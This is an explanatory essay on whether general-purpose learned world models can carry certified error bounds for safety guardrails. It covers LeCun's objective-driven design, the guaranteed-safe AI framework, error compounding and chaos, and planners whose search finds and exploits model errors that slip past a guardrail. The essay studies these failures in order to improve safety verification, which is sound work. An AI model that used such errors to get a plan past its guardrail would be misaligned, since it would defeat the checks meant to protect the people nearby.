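# Can large general-purpose world models come with certified error bounds?

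## World models, guardrails and what a certified error bound says

A world model predicts what will happen after a given action. For decades, control engineers have planned with hand-written mathematical models of single machines. AI researchers now train neural networks to make such predictions from video and sensor data, and some hope that one large network will eventually work for many machines, places and tasks.

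Some proposals for safe AI depend on a large general-purpose world model. The system uses the model to predict the results of its possible actions, and a guardrail (a fixed rule or cost) rejects plans whose predicted results are unsafe. The guardrail acts only on predictions, so it protects people only as far as those predictions are accurate. This is why there is interest in a certified error bound, which is a stated limit on the model's prediction error, with a checkable argument that the limit holds under listed assumptions. It is hard to say whether anyone can give a useful bound for a model this large and general, so it helps to begin with a small machine.

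### A robot in a hospital corridor

Suppose a robot carries medicines from a hospital pharmacy to a ward. It is 0.6 m wide and drives along a corridor 2.4 m wide, which it shares with nurses, patients and visitors. The hospital requires it to stay at least 0.5 m from every person at all times. This requirement is the robot's safety specification, a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable.

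The robot's software describes the corridor by a state, which consists of the robot's position and speed, each person's position, and which doors are open. An action is a speed and a steering angle for the next half-second. Given a state and an action, the world model predicts the state half a second later. To look further ahead, the software feeds that predicted state back into the model with the next action. The number of steps in a plan is its horizon, so a plan with a horizon of twenty takes twenty predictions and covers ten seconds.

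Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and Turing Award winner, uses the term in the same way. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him defining it as a system that predicts the next state from the current state and an imagined action. He added that a system that acts without being able to predict the consequences might be dangerous.

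### LeCun's design and the claim that it is safe

LeCun published a design for such systems in 2022 and calls it objective-driven AI. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) describes its parts, which can be illustrated with the robot in the corridor. A perception module estimates the current state from camera and scanner readings. The world model predicts the states that a proposed sequence of actions would produce. A task cost measures how far the robot would still be from the ward, and a guardrail cost penalises unsafe states anywhere along the predicted route. The software then searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost. LeCun points out that this is identical to model predictive control, an established engineering method, and *World Models* (LeCun, 2026) traces the underlying idea to work on optimal control in 1962.

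The main novelty is that the world model is learned from data. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of lecture notes on the design, splits the cost into a hard-wired part that training cannot alter and a trainable "critic" that predicts future costs. So in the corridor, the 0.5 m rule stays fixed, but the software applies it to distances that a trained network supplies.

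In the 2024 slides, LeCun asks for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", and he describes the guardrails as immutable terms that ensure safety. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he contrasts this with large language models, which developers make safer by fine-tuning (further training). Fine-tuning changes what the network tends to do, but it puts no fixed rule between the network and its next action. In LeCun's design, every action has to come from a search that includes the guardrail.

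This difference is real, but it supports a narrower claim than the slogan suggests. If the guardrail is strict and the search respects it, the robot will never carry out a plan that its model predicts to be unsafe, but it could still carry out an unsafe plan that the model wrongly predicts to be safe.

A guardrail that is only a cost can be outweighed by another cost. If passing 0.4 m from a nurse adds 5 points and delivering the medicine late adds 8, the search will select the near miss. LeCun's 2026 wording is stricter. He now writes that guardrail objectives "implement safety constraints" and that the system accomplishes its task subject to them, which suggests a limit that no gain elsewhere can override. His list of aims in the same slides includes "controllable and safe", without the earlier remark about fine-tuning. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a commentary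 on the 2022 paper, objects that LeCun mentions cost terms for safety but does not specify them. That gap is easy to fill for a robot that has to keep its distance, but not for a system that gives medical advice.

Observer reported in June 2026 that LeCun's company AMI Labs is building world models that learn from real-world data, and agents that use these models to choose actions in areas such as industrial control, robotics and health care. Fortune (2025) reported that AMI Labs' partner Nabla, a health-technology company, would use the models to develop AI systems that the US Food and Drug Administration could certify.

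### Why the guardrail needs a number

Suppose the robot's model predicts that a plan will keep the robot 0.6 m from a nurse. The guardrail requires 0.5 m, so the plan passes. If the prediction is 0.3 m too high, the robot comes within 0.3 m of the nurse and breaks the rule, even though every component worked as designed.

The remedy is to add a margin to the required clearance. If *p* is the predicted clearance and *e* is the largest possible error, the true clearance is at least *p* − *e*. To be sure of 0.5 m, the guardrail must require *p* to be at least 0.5 + *e*. With an error of at most 0.3 m, the predicted clearance must be at least 0.8 m.

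If a nurse stands against one wall, taking up 0.5 m of the corridor's width, and the robot keeps 0.1 m from the other wall, the gap between them is 1.2 m. That is 0.4 m more than the guardrail requires, so the plan passes. If the error can be as large as 3 m, the required gap grows to 3.5 m, which is more than the width of the corridor, and no plan that takes the robot past a person can pass. Standing still doesn't help either once somebody comes within 3.5 m.

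A bound can be true and still be useless. In this corridor, a robot that must allow for an error of more than 0.7 m cannot pass the nurse. Someone could easily certify that the model never misplaces a person by more than the length of the building. The certificate would be sound, but the robot would have to stay in the pharmacy. When a developer claims to have a bound, its size is worth checking before its proof.

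### The guaranteed-safe AI proposal

LeCun's 2026 slides give no limit on the world model's error. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to requiring one. It describes a family of approaches with three components: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier, which uses the world model to check a plan or system against the specification. The AI that proposes the plans can remain a black box, as long as nothing it proposes is carried out until the verifier has approved it. Dalrymple directed a programme along these lines at ARIA, a British research funding agency.

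The definition sets three conditions. The specification should encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification "with respect to the world model". The world model should cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, if feasible, over-approximate them conservatively.

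The verifier can prove that the robot keeps its distance from the nurse only "with respect to the world model". Only the coverage condition connects the modelled nurse to the real one, and that condition requires an error bound. To over-approximate, the model returns a disc that contains every place the nurse could reach in half a second, rather than a single predicted point. If the robot stays at least 0.5 m from the whole disc, it stays at least 0.5 m from her, but larger discs rule out more plans.

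The world model that Dalrymple and colleagues ask for needs only as much detail as the specification and the system's surroundings require. The robot's model can ignore what the nurse is thinking about as long as it covers where she can walk. This makes the task easier for a robot with one job, but it helps much less with a general-purpose model, whose builders do not know in advance which specifications people will check against it. LeCun aims for this kind of generality. He ends the 2026 slides by asking whether layered models that predict at several levels of detail could yield "universal causal models of any complex system", human bodies included. A certificate for such a model would have to cover every quantity that a future specification might mention, or someone would have to issue a new certificate for each use.

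The paper also ranks world models on six levels by how much safety each would provide if its builders succeeded. The corridor examples in the table are illustrations.

| Level | World model | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data | A controller trained on recordings of past deliveries |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts where everyone will be next |
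| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test against models that humans have made | A network that proposes explicit models of foot traffic and gives due weight to published ones |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Equations for wheels, brakes and walking speeds, with every line checked |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | A braking model that provably includes every stop the real brakes can produce |
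| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that the software never commands more than walking speed, whatever happens around it |

A sound abstraction, the term used at Level 4, is a simpler model that provably over-approximates the detailed system, meaning that its set of possible outcomes always includes everything the detailed system can do.

Dalrymple and colleagues include LeCun's 2022 design among the approaches they place on these levels. Going only by the wording of the levels, a neural network trained on video belongs at Level 1 if no expert has audited its internal states, however firmly the designers have wired in the guardrail. It could move up if it produced explicit causal models that people can inspect. One system may also mix levels. For example, it may model its brakes well and the people around it less well, and a guarantee about people can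 then be no stronger than its model of people.

One objection is that the world may be too complex for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. First, a model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where the model is poor. Second, if an AI could reliably carry out a complicated and dangerous plan, that would show that accurate prediction is possible. Third, every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, but a world model at least states those beliefs explicitly, so others can read them.

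The last reply seems right. The first is also sound, but in the corridor example, a model that correctly reports an error of up to 3 m gives a guarantee under which the robot does not move. The second reply doesn't establish enough for a certificate, because a network may predict very well without anyone having a checkable argument that it will continue to do so.

### When no one can give the odds

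Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which no one can attach trustworthy probabilities. If a side door has opened during 2% of the robot's trips on ordinary weekdays, then 2% is a reasonable estimate for a trip on the next ordinary weekday. Nobody has such a record for the day of a hospital open house, so the uncertainty about the door that day is Knightian.

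A model that handles it badly will use a single number anyway, probably 2%. A better option is a nondeterministic model, which lists the possible outcomes, here that the door opens or stays shut, without assigning them probabilities. The verifier must then show that the plan is safe in both cases. A less strict option, also better than a single number, is to use a range. Suppose the hospital is confident only that the chance of the door opening is between 2% and 50%, and that when it does open, the robot comes too close to someone one time in ten. The chance of a violation is then between 0.2% and 5%, and the guarantee has to use 5% because the true chance could be that high.

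Dalrymple and colleagues build both options into their formal definition. Their world model is a function

*m* : *S* × *A* → 𝒫(Δ(*O* × *S*)),

where *S* is the set of states, *A* the set of actions and *O* the set of observations. Δ stands for probability distributions and 𝒫 for sets of them. So for a given state and action, the model returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system observes. If the set has one member, this is an ordinary probabilistic model. If it contains every distribution over "opens" and "stays shut", it amounts to the bare list. The larger the set, the less the model claims to know, and the harder it becomes for a plan to pass.

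### The five parts of a bound

"The model is accurate to 0.3 m" is too incomplete to check. A full version for the robot might read: "In the main corridor of this hospital, by day and with at most ten people present, there is a probability of at least 99.99% per plan that the predicted distance to each person is within 0.3 m of the true distance at every one of the next twenty steps. This assumes that the scanner works to its specification and nobody moves faster than 3 m per second." This claim has five parts.

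- The quantity is the distance to each person, in metres. This needs care with LeCun's models, which predict in an abstract representation, a list of numbers with no physical unit. A small error in those numbers limits the error in metres only if someone has also bounded the step that converts one into the other.
- The operating domain is the list of conditions under which the guarantee is claimed to hold: this corridor, by day, with at most ten people. At night, or in the car park, there is no guarantee.
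- The horizon is twenty steps. The one-step error, which is the gap between prediction and reality after a single time step, may be a few centimetres. That figure does not settle what the error will be ten seconds later.
- The confidence is 99.99% per plan. A robot that carries out 500 plans a day should then expect up to one failure every twenty days, which the hospital may or may not find acceptable.
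- The assumptions are the working scanner and the top speed of 3 m per second. If a child runs faster than that, nobody has refuted the bound, but it no longer protects the child.

Engineers in established fields give assurances in much the same form. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, a podcast interview, Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, gives the example of a bridge with less than a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing over the next ten years if its load never exceeds three tons. Her example includes the quantity, the confidence, the time horizon and the main limit on use. The remaining assumptions, such as those about steel and maintenance, are in the engineers' files. A 2026 University of York article on world models in autonomous systems likewise lists assumptions, uncertainty, operational boundaries and assurance evidence among the things that safety-critical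 use requires beyond good predictions.

### Bounds and estimates

A worst-case bound means that the error never exceeds 0.3 m inside the operating domain and under the assumptions, so a single counterexample refutes it. A probabilistic bound allows exceptions but limits how often they occur, as in the 99.99% above. Both kinds can be certified, because each states a definite limit, and someone can write an argument from the assumptions to that limit for others to check.

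A calibrated estimate doesn't limit a model's error in any particular situation, because calibration only describes how forecasts matched outcomes on average over the cases counted. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 99% chance happen 99% of the time. Suppose the robot's model gives each of 10,000 crossings a 99% chance of being safe, and 9,900 are safe. All 100 failures may still have happened during the 200 crossings that coincided with an emergency call, when staff were running. Only half of the crossings in those conditions would then have been safe, despite the 99% forecast.

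Such a record is still useful evidence. It can support a probabilistic bound when combined with a justified assumption about how future crossings resemble the recorded ones and a statistical theorem that accounts for bad luck in the sample. The certificate then depends on the assumption and the theorem as much as on the record. Whoever states the bound also has to specify whether the operating domain includes emergencies, since an average over all crossings could hide the same cluster of failures.

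Dalrymple and colleagues are more permissive in one respect. Alongside proofs and sound bounds on probability, they accept an estimate of an upper bound that converges on the right answer as computing time grows. After any finite time, such an estimate may still be too low by an unknown amount, so it is not a certified bound until someone can also limit the remaining gap. Their own 0-to-10 scale for verifiers reflects this distinction. For strong guarantees they ask for at least Level 8, the first level at which a formula shows how much a finite run has left uncovered.

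LeCun advises other researchers to abandon probabilistic models in favour of energy-based ones, which makes a probabilistic error bound harder to obtain. Energy-based models give each possible outcome a score, low for plausible outcomes and high for implausible ones. The scores rank the nurse's possible next moves but do not give the probability of each. Turning them into probabilities requires normalising them over all possible outcomes, and LeCun considers probabilistic models intractable for data as rich as video. In his 2024 slides, he describes another approach, in which the planner sweeps through a set of plausible predictions and chooses the plan with the best worst case. That could support a worst-case bound if someone can show that the set always includes what the nurse does.

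## How errors grow with the length of a plan and the search for one

The example bound for the hospital robot covered twenty steps, or ten seconds. The whole trip from the pharmacy to the ward might take 1,000 steps, or a little over eight minutes. A model that is accurate over one half-second step may be badly wrong by the end of the trip, so before anyone chooses a method of bounding the error, it helps to work out how small the one-step error has to be. That depends on the length of the plan, whether small errors grow or shrink with time, and how many plans the software considers before it picks one.

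### The chance that every step is right

A prediction is wrong if it misses the truth by more than a chosen tolerance, such as 0.3 m. Let *e* be the largest probability that the model is wrong at any one step, whatever happened at the steps before. The first prediction is right with probability at least 1 − *e*. If it is right, the second is right with probability at least 1 − *e*, so both are right with probability at least (1 − *e*)². By the same argument, all *n* predictions are right with probability at least (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

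Dalrymple and colleagues use this bound in a footnote to extend a proof about the model to the real world. If the verifier proves that a plan meets the safety specification for *n* steps in the model, the plan meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

This works even if the errors at different steps are not independent, but the limit *e* must hold after every possible history, which is a strong requirement. A robot that has just misjudged one nurse is probably near something it handles badly, such as a glass door or a crowd around a trolley, and its next prediction must still be right with probability at least 1 − *e*. An average error rate from a test log does not show that the limit holds after every history.

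If a model is right 99.9% of the time at each step, the guarantee over 1,000 steps is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. To guarantee 99% over the same number of steps, *e* must be about 0.00001, or one wrong prediction in 100,000. For quick estimates, the chance of at least one wrong step is never more than *n* × *e*. The example bound of 99.99% over twenty steps therefore needs an *e* of about 0.000005, or one in 200,000. The section on testing covers how many trials it takes to establish such a rate.

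These figures are lower bounds. Many wrong predictions do no harm, because the nurse is further away than the model predicted or the robot was going to stop anyway. The true rate of violations may therefore be far lower than *n* × *e*, but a certificate can use a lower rate only if someone proves it.

### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning, in which software learns to act by collecting rewards, has its own version of this result, called the simulation lemma. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published it in 2002. The lemma bounds the error in a model's estimate of how much reward a policy (a rule for choosing actions) will collect.

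Suppose each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and a reward *t* steps ahead counts γᵗ as much as a reward now, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The largest possible total is then 1/(1 − γ). This is also an effective horizon, so γ = 0.999 corresponds to about 1,000 steps. For the robot, the reward could be one point for every step until it first comes too close to someone, and nothing afterwards.

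Now suppose that in every state the model puts at most a share *e* of the probability in the wrong place, and that it misjudges each reward by at most *r*. In this notation, the lemma as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it limits the error in the total to

*r*/(1 − γ) + γ*e*/(1 − γ)².

The second term contains the square of the effective horizon, so doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the possible error. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this quadratic growth as the reason some researchers run their learned models forward for fewer than ten steps at a time.

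With *e* = 0.001, *r* = 0 and γ = 0.999, the formula allows an error of 999 points out of 1,000, which makes it uninformative. Lobel and Parr explain why it is so loose. The usual proof adds *e* at every step, so after enough steps the probability counted as misplaced exceeds 1. They instead track the overlap, meaning the probability on which the model and reality still agree. At least a share 1 − *e* of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − *e*)ᵗ, the expression from the footnote, is left after *t* steps. This lowers the largest possible error to about 500 points. At *e* = 0.00001, both versions give about 10 points, or 1%.

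Lobel and Parr also prove that their bound is the tightest possible without further assumptions. Their example has two systems that differ by exactly *e*. One always stays in a good state, while the other has probability *e* at each step of moving permanently to a bad state. The difference between the two totals equals the bound. A developer who claims a guarantee that weakens more slowly with the horizon must therefore be relying on an extra fact about the system, such as that it recovers from errors.

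### LeCun's formula and his own design

In a 2023 talk, LeCun used the same formula against large language models. These models write an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of being wrong, he argued, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially with length. He concluded that nobody can make these models factual.

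LeCun treats the earlier argument's lower limit as an exact value. It is exact only if every token carries the same risk and mistakes are permanent, but a language model can write a wrong intermediate result and correct it two lines later. If those assumptions did hold, his argument would apply equally to his own design, in which a world model also feeds each prediction into the next. A rollout of 1,000 steps at *e* = 0.001 would have the same 37% chance of containing no errors.

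The reply on LeCun's behalf is that his system doesn't have to rely on a long rollout. Under model predictive control, the robot predicts twenty steps, carries out only the first action, then scans the corridor again and makes a new plan. The new scan replaces the predicted positions with measured ones, so the accumulated error drops back to the scanner's error. Even on a trip of 1,000 steps, the robot never relies on a prediction that extends more than ten seconds beyond its latest scan.

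Replanning from fresh observations resets the size of the error, but every cycle is still another chance to fail. If each half-second cycle has a probability *e* of letting a harmful action through, the guaranteed probability that none gets through in 1,000 cycles is (1 − *e*)¹⁰⁰⁰. Replanning helps because *e* can be much smaller when the model only has to be right about the next second or so.

Replanning also works only if there is time to act on the new observation. A robot's plan must therefore extend at least to the point where the robot could safely stop. Stopping takes a second or two for a slow robot and several minutes for a loaded oil tanker. A system that recommends an injection must plan for the whole time the drug stays in the body, because the injection cannot be undone.

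A short look-ahead also makes a planner less competent. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) studied robot models that predict in an abstract representation. With a five-step rollout, the models guided actions reliably only towards targets five to ten steps away, while the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. A predictor 81 times larger did not extend this range. Even when the planner used the real simulator instead of a learned model, its success rate fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five to twenty steps away, because it could not look far enough ahead. Developers therefore have a reason to lengthen the horizon, unless they can supply nearby intermediate targets or plan with coarser steps, which a later section covers.

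### How a step stretches an error

The probabilistic argument accounts for the number of wrong steps but not the size of their errors, which a worst-case bound has to include. Here *e* is the largest one-step error in millimetres, and *L* is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the difference between two states. If the model starts from a position that is 10 mm off and *L* is 1.1, the step can increase that error to as much as 11 mm, and the model's own one-step error of up to *e* is added to that.

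Write *E*ₙ for the error after *n* steps. Then *E*ₙ is at most *L* × *E*ₙ₋₁ + *e*. If the starting state is exact, the first step gives *e*, the second gives *e* + *Le*, and the third gives *e* + *Le* + *L*²*e*. After *n* steps the sum is

*e*(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*ⁿ⁻¹) = *e*(*L*ⁿ − 1)/(*L* − 1).

When *L* is exactly 1, the sum is simply *n* × *e*. The table shows the result for a one-step error of 1 mm.

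| Stretching factor *L* | After 20 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.8 mm | 9.9 mm | just under 10 mm |
| 1 | 20 mm | 50 mm | 100 mm |
| 1.1 | 57 mm | 1.16 m | 138 m |

With *L* = 0.9, old errors shrink at each step, so the total stays below *e*/(1 − *L*), here 10 mm, however long the plan is. With *L* = 1.1, the total passes one metre within 25 seconds.

The formula can also be solved for the one-step accuracy that a guardrail needs. Suppose the robot can tolerate a total error of 0.3 m and *L* is 1.1. The one-step error can then be at most about 5 mm for a twenty-step plan and a quarter of a millimetre for fifty steps. For a hundred steps, the limit is about two thousandths of a millimetre, which no corridor scanner can check. At that point, improving the one-step model is no longer practical, and only a shorter plan or a smaller *L* will help.

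Any error in the starting state adds a further *L*ⁿ times its own size. If a scanner is off by 10 mm and *L* = 1.1, that adds another 1.17 m after fifty steps.

A certificate has to use the largest stretching factor anywhere in the operating domain, so one region with a large factor can make the bound too loose to be useful. Where objects touch, slip or fall, *L* can be enormous for a single step even if it is below 1 everywhere else. For example, if a cup is at the edge of a table, one push may leave it standing while an almost identical push sends it to the floor.

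One way to reduce the compounding is to chain together fewer predictions. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a model that takes the current state and a whole sequence of actions and predicts the resulting state without computing the states in between. This substantially slowed the growth of error on four planning tasks. But to certify such a model, the developer needs a separate error limit for each sequence length, because they can no longer derive all the limits from a single one-step error.

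### Chaos and the price of better measurement

In a chaotic system, tiny differences between two starting states grow exponentially on average, even though the system is deterministic. The Lyapunov exponent λ is the average rate of this growth. A small starting error δ grows to about δ × exp(λ*t*) after a time *t*, and stops growing once it is as large as the system's ordinary variation.

The forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerance *D*, at time ln(*D*/δ)/λ. Dividing the starting error δ by ten adds ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to this time. That is about 3.3 doubling times, whether the starting error was a metre or a micrometre.

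Suppose errors in the corridor grow by 10% per half-second step, the tolerance is 0.3 m, and the model is perfect. A scanner accurate to 10 mm then allows about 18 seconds of useful prediction, one accurate to 1 mm allows about 30, and one accurate to 0.1 mm allows about 42. Each tenfold improvement in accuracy adds about 12 seconds but costs more than the previous one.

The Lyapunov exponent averages error growth over a long run, so a system with a small exponent can still pass through short phases in which errors grow very fast. A worst-case certificate therefore needs the maximum, *L*, or at least a bound on error growth along the planned route.

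### What weather forecasting shows

Weather forecasting is the best available test of learned models in a chaotic system, because every forecast can be checked against the actual weather within days. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train a network on about forty years of reconstructed global weather to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours later, then feed each prediction back in as the next input. The resulting forecasts beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures of accuracy, and leading forecasting centres have begun to use them.

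The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere is harder to predict than the simple exponential case. Errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow much faster than errors in large weather systems, and they spread to larger scales. Finer measurement removes the large errors but leaves the small, fast-growing ones, so each refinement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first refinement added four days and each later one added half as much as the one before, even infinitely many refinements would add no more than eight days in total. Meteorologists call this limit the real butterfly effect.

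The usual estimate of how far ahead weather can be forecast is about two weeks. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace this figure to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. They also cite a 2019 estimate that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

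Learned models do not reproduce this behaviour. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) ran a learned model several times from very slightly different starting conditions. Such differences grow quickly in standard weather models, but they grew only slowly in the learned model. According to LMU Munich's summary of the work, the model would significantly overestimate how predictable the atmosphere is. In a 2026 follow-up on several newer models, Selz and Craig found none that reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no accelerated growth, and others showed it only because of numerical noise.

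Hassanzadeh and colleagues' explanation is that the training data leave out small, fast processes. They tested this idea on a standard set of equations with 8 slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, learned a system whose Lyapunov exponent was about eight times too small. A network trained on the full data learned roughly the right exponent, but its forecasts were about seven times worse. They then ran the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, a learned model from 2023. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The version with one-hour steps showed fast error growth resembling the butterfly effect and gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days. The hourly version chains 24 times as many predictions over the same period, so ordinary compounding of errors may account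 for part of that drop.

As Hassanzadeh and colleagues say, a model that misses the butterfly effect but predicts next week's weather accurately is a good trade-off for a forecaster. However, it can mislead someone trying to certify an error bound. The bound can use *L* from the learned model, provided that *e* is measured against reality and so includes the effect of everything the model leaves out. But a developer who only nudges the starting state, reruns the model and measures how far the results spread has left out *e*, and the spread will look reassuringly small.

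### Longer limits in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit. For 732 starting times in 2020, they searched for the starting state from which GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, would have best predicted the weather that followed. These adjusted starting states cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a subset of 61 cases that they optimised over 32 days, the forecasts kept useful skill for 27.5 days. Vonich and Hakim infer that the atmosphere is probably at least this predictable at large scales, and that small-scale errors may affect large scales less than Lorenz thought.

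The search used the weather that the forecast was supposed to predict, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. The adjusted states also worked much less well in Pangu-Weather than in GraphCast. The largest error reduction in Pangu-Weather was 21%, on day four, when the reduction in GraphCast was 62%. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted information, which explains some of the gap. Vonich and Hakim accept that the search also compensated for faults specific to GraphCast.

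In a later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) made small corrections to GraphCast's weights instead of changing the starting state. The forecasts improved by a similar amount, so a good fit to the past could not show whether the starting state or the model had caused the error. When they accepted changes to the starting state only if Pangu-Weather's forecast improved too, the difference between the two models' gains shrank from 64% to 10%.

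The distinction between starting error and model error matters for the worst-case formula because a starting error enters once and grows, while a new model error enters at every step. A developer who cannot tell them apart cannot fill in the formula. If the two-week limit does turn out to be too pessimistic, forecasters would have room to improve, but that would not bound the error in the forecasts they actually issue.

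### Ensembles

Forecasters deal with chaos by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states or with random variations in the model. If 15 of 50 forecasts show rain, the forecasters announce a 30% chance of rain. A well-calibrated ensemble is valuable, but calibration describes an average over many occasions, as with the robot's crossings in the previous section.

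Even a perfect ensemble does not always enclose the actual temperature. If it behaves exactly like one more member of a fifty-member ensemble, the actual temperature is equally likely to take any of 51 places in the ranking. It therefore falls outside the range of the fifty forecasts 2 times in 51, or about 4% of the time. A guardrail that treated that range as a limit would fail equally often.

Real ensembles fall short of this ideal. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) compared four leading probabilistic learned models, among them GenCast and NeuralGCM-ENS, with a physics-based ensemble. The learned models forecast skilfully but struggled to reproduce the rapid early growth of spread at small scales. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point to earlier findings that learned models miss unprecedented extremes, and ask whether the missing physics is part of the reason. Errors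 on these extremes matter most for safety, because a certificate would have to cover record floods and storms, which are too rare to affect an average score much.

### What stays predictable

Chaos rules out long-range forecasts of particular events, but not every safety specification needs them. We can predict that July in Chicago will be warmer than January, even though we can't forecast the temperature on a given afternoon that month. A specification such as "the reservoir overflows at most once in a hundred years" likewise concerns long-run statistics. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that learned climate models can reproduce such statistics closely, but they also cite simplified models that lacked some variables and responded wrongly when outside conditions changed. A model may therefore get the statistics of the present climate right but those of a warmer one wrong. Long-run statistics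 also don't help a guardrail decide whether a robot may pass a particular nurse at a particular moment.

Feedback control is more directly useful. A broom balanced upright on a still hand falls within a second or two, and no measurement is precise enough to predict for long which way it will go. A hand that keeps correcting its tilt can hold it up indefinitely. The broom's exact path remains unpredictable, but its angle stays within narrow limits because each correction removes more error than has built up since the last one.

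In the formula, the controller has brought *L* below 1. If the robot steers back towards the middle of its lane at every step and *L* is 0.9, a disturbance of up to 1 mm per step never moves it more than 10 mm off line, however many steps it takes. This seems the most promising answer to the objection from chaos, since engineers can choose *L* to some extent when they design the controller. The resulting guarantee covers only what the controller can influence, which includes the robot's position but not the nurse's.

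### What the search for a plan does

The calculations so far assume a plan given in advance. In LeCun's design and most others, software searches many plans for the one with the lowest predicted cost, which changes how the error is calculated.

Suppose the guardrail, relying on the model's predictions, wrongly passes one in 10,000 unsafe plans. If the search considers 10,000 unsafe plans and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The planner is then quite likely to choose it. Driving straight past the nurse is faster than waiting for her to move, so that shortcut ranks first once the guardrail has wrongly passed it.

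Errors on similar plans are rarely independent in practice, so the 63% can be too high, because 10,000 nearly identical plans may succeed or fail together. But a search tries plans similar to those that have scored well so far, which makes it more likely than random sampling to find errors that make plans look good. To keep the chance that any of 10,000 unsafe plans passes below 1%, whether or not the errors are independent, the rate of false passes has to be below one in a million.

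The effect of search on an error bound depends on whether the error rate applies to every situation or is an average. The simulation lemma assumes that the model is nearly right in every state and for every action, so its bound holds for whichever plan the search returns. A test usually gives only the average error over the situations it includes. The model may be almost perfect on most plans and very wrong on a few, and a search for the plan with the best predicted result is likely to find those few. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* includes a second version of the lemma for this weaker case. It starts from the average error on recorded data and adds a penalty for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data, which is a long way for a planner that searches widely.

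Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect on published world models, including LeWM, which LeCun helped to develop. The planner in their main experiments searches in 30 rounds of 300 action sequences, for a total of 9,000 candidates. It draws the first 300 at random, and in each later round it draws sequences that resemble the 30 with the lowest predicted cost from the round before. They carried out the current best plan in a simulator after every round to see whether longer searches gave better plans.

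On a task called Wall, in which an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms, plans failed more often after more rounds of search. With a model called DINO-WM, the plan succeeded on 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that the planner had solved at some round. In one case the model predicted that the agent would reach its goal, but in the simulator the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall.

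The effect varied widely across thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. Seven lost 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%, with two losing none. These are small simulated tasks, and the failures were missed goals, not injuries. But a guardrail is also a quantity that the planner tries to minimize, so the same mechanism would work against it.

Two obvious defences did poorly. Tian and colleagues tried to recognise the bad plans from the model's predictions and the planned actions, but none of their attempts scored above 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. They also restricted the planner to actions within the range of the training data. This reduced the loss on Wall from 52% to 37%, but the loss stayed at 16% on Cube, a robot-arm task where the planner was combining ordinary actions into sequences that the model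 mispredicted.

The cause on Wall was a mistake in the data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, and its error on held-out data looked normal, but the planner chose oversized actions that exploited the inconsistency. After the model was retrained on corrected positions, the final plan succeeded on 82% of problems.

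Replanning recovered much of the lost performance in some cases. On Wall, with each search cut off after ten rounds, the agent succeeded on 88% of problems by its second plan. On Cube, replanning raised success only from 64% to 70%. An agent that recovers with its second plan has already carried out the first, which is harmless in a simulated room but may not be in a hospital ward.

Tian and colleagues propose a better defence, in which a small additional network infers from the predicted states which actions would have produced them. A penalty applies if these differ from the actions in the plan. This raised success without replanning from 39% to 76% on Wall, and from 64% to 79% on Cube. The penalty is useful but does not bound the error, because it is also learned and is part of the search. When Tian and colleagues doubled the number of rounds on Wall, success with the check fell from 76%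 to 65%.

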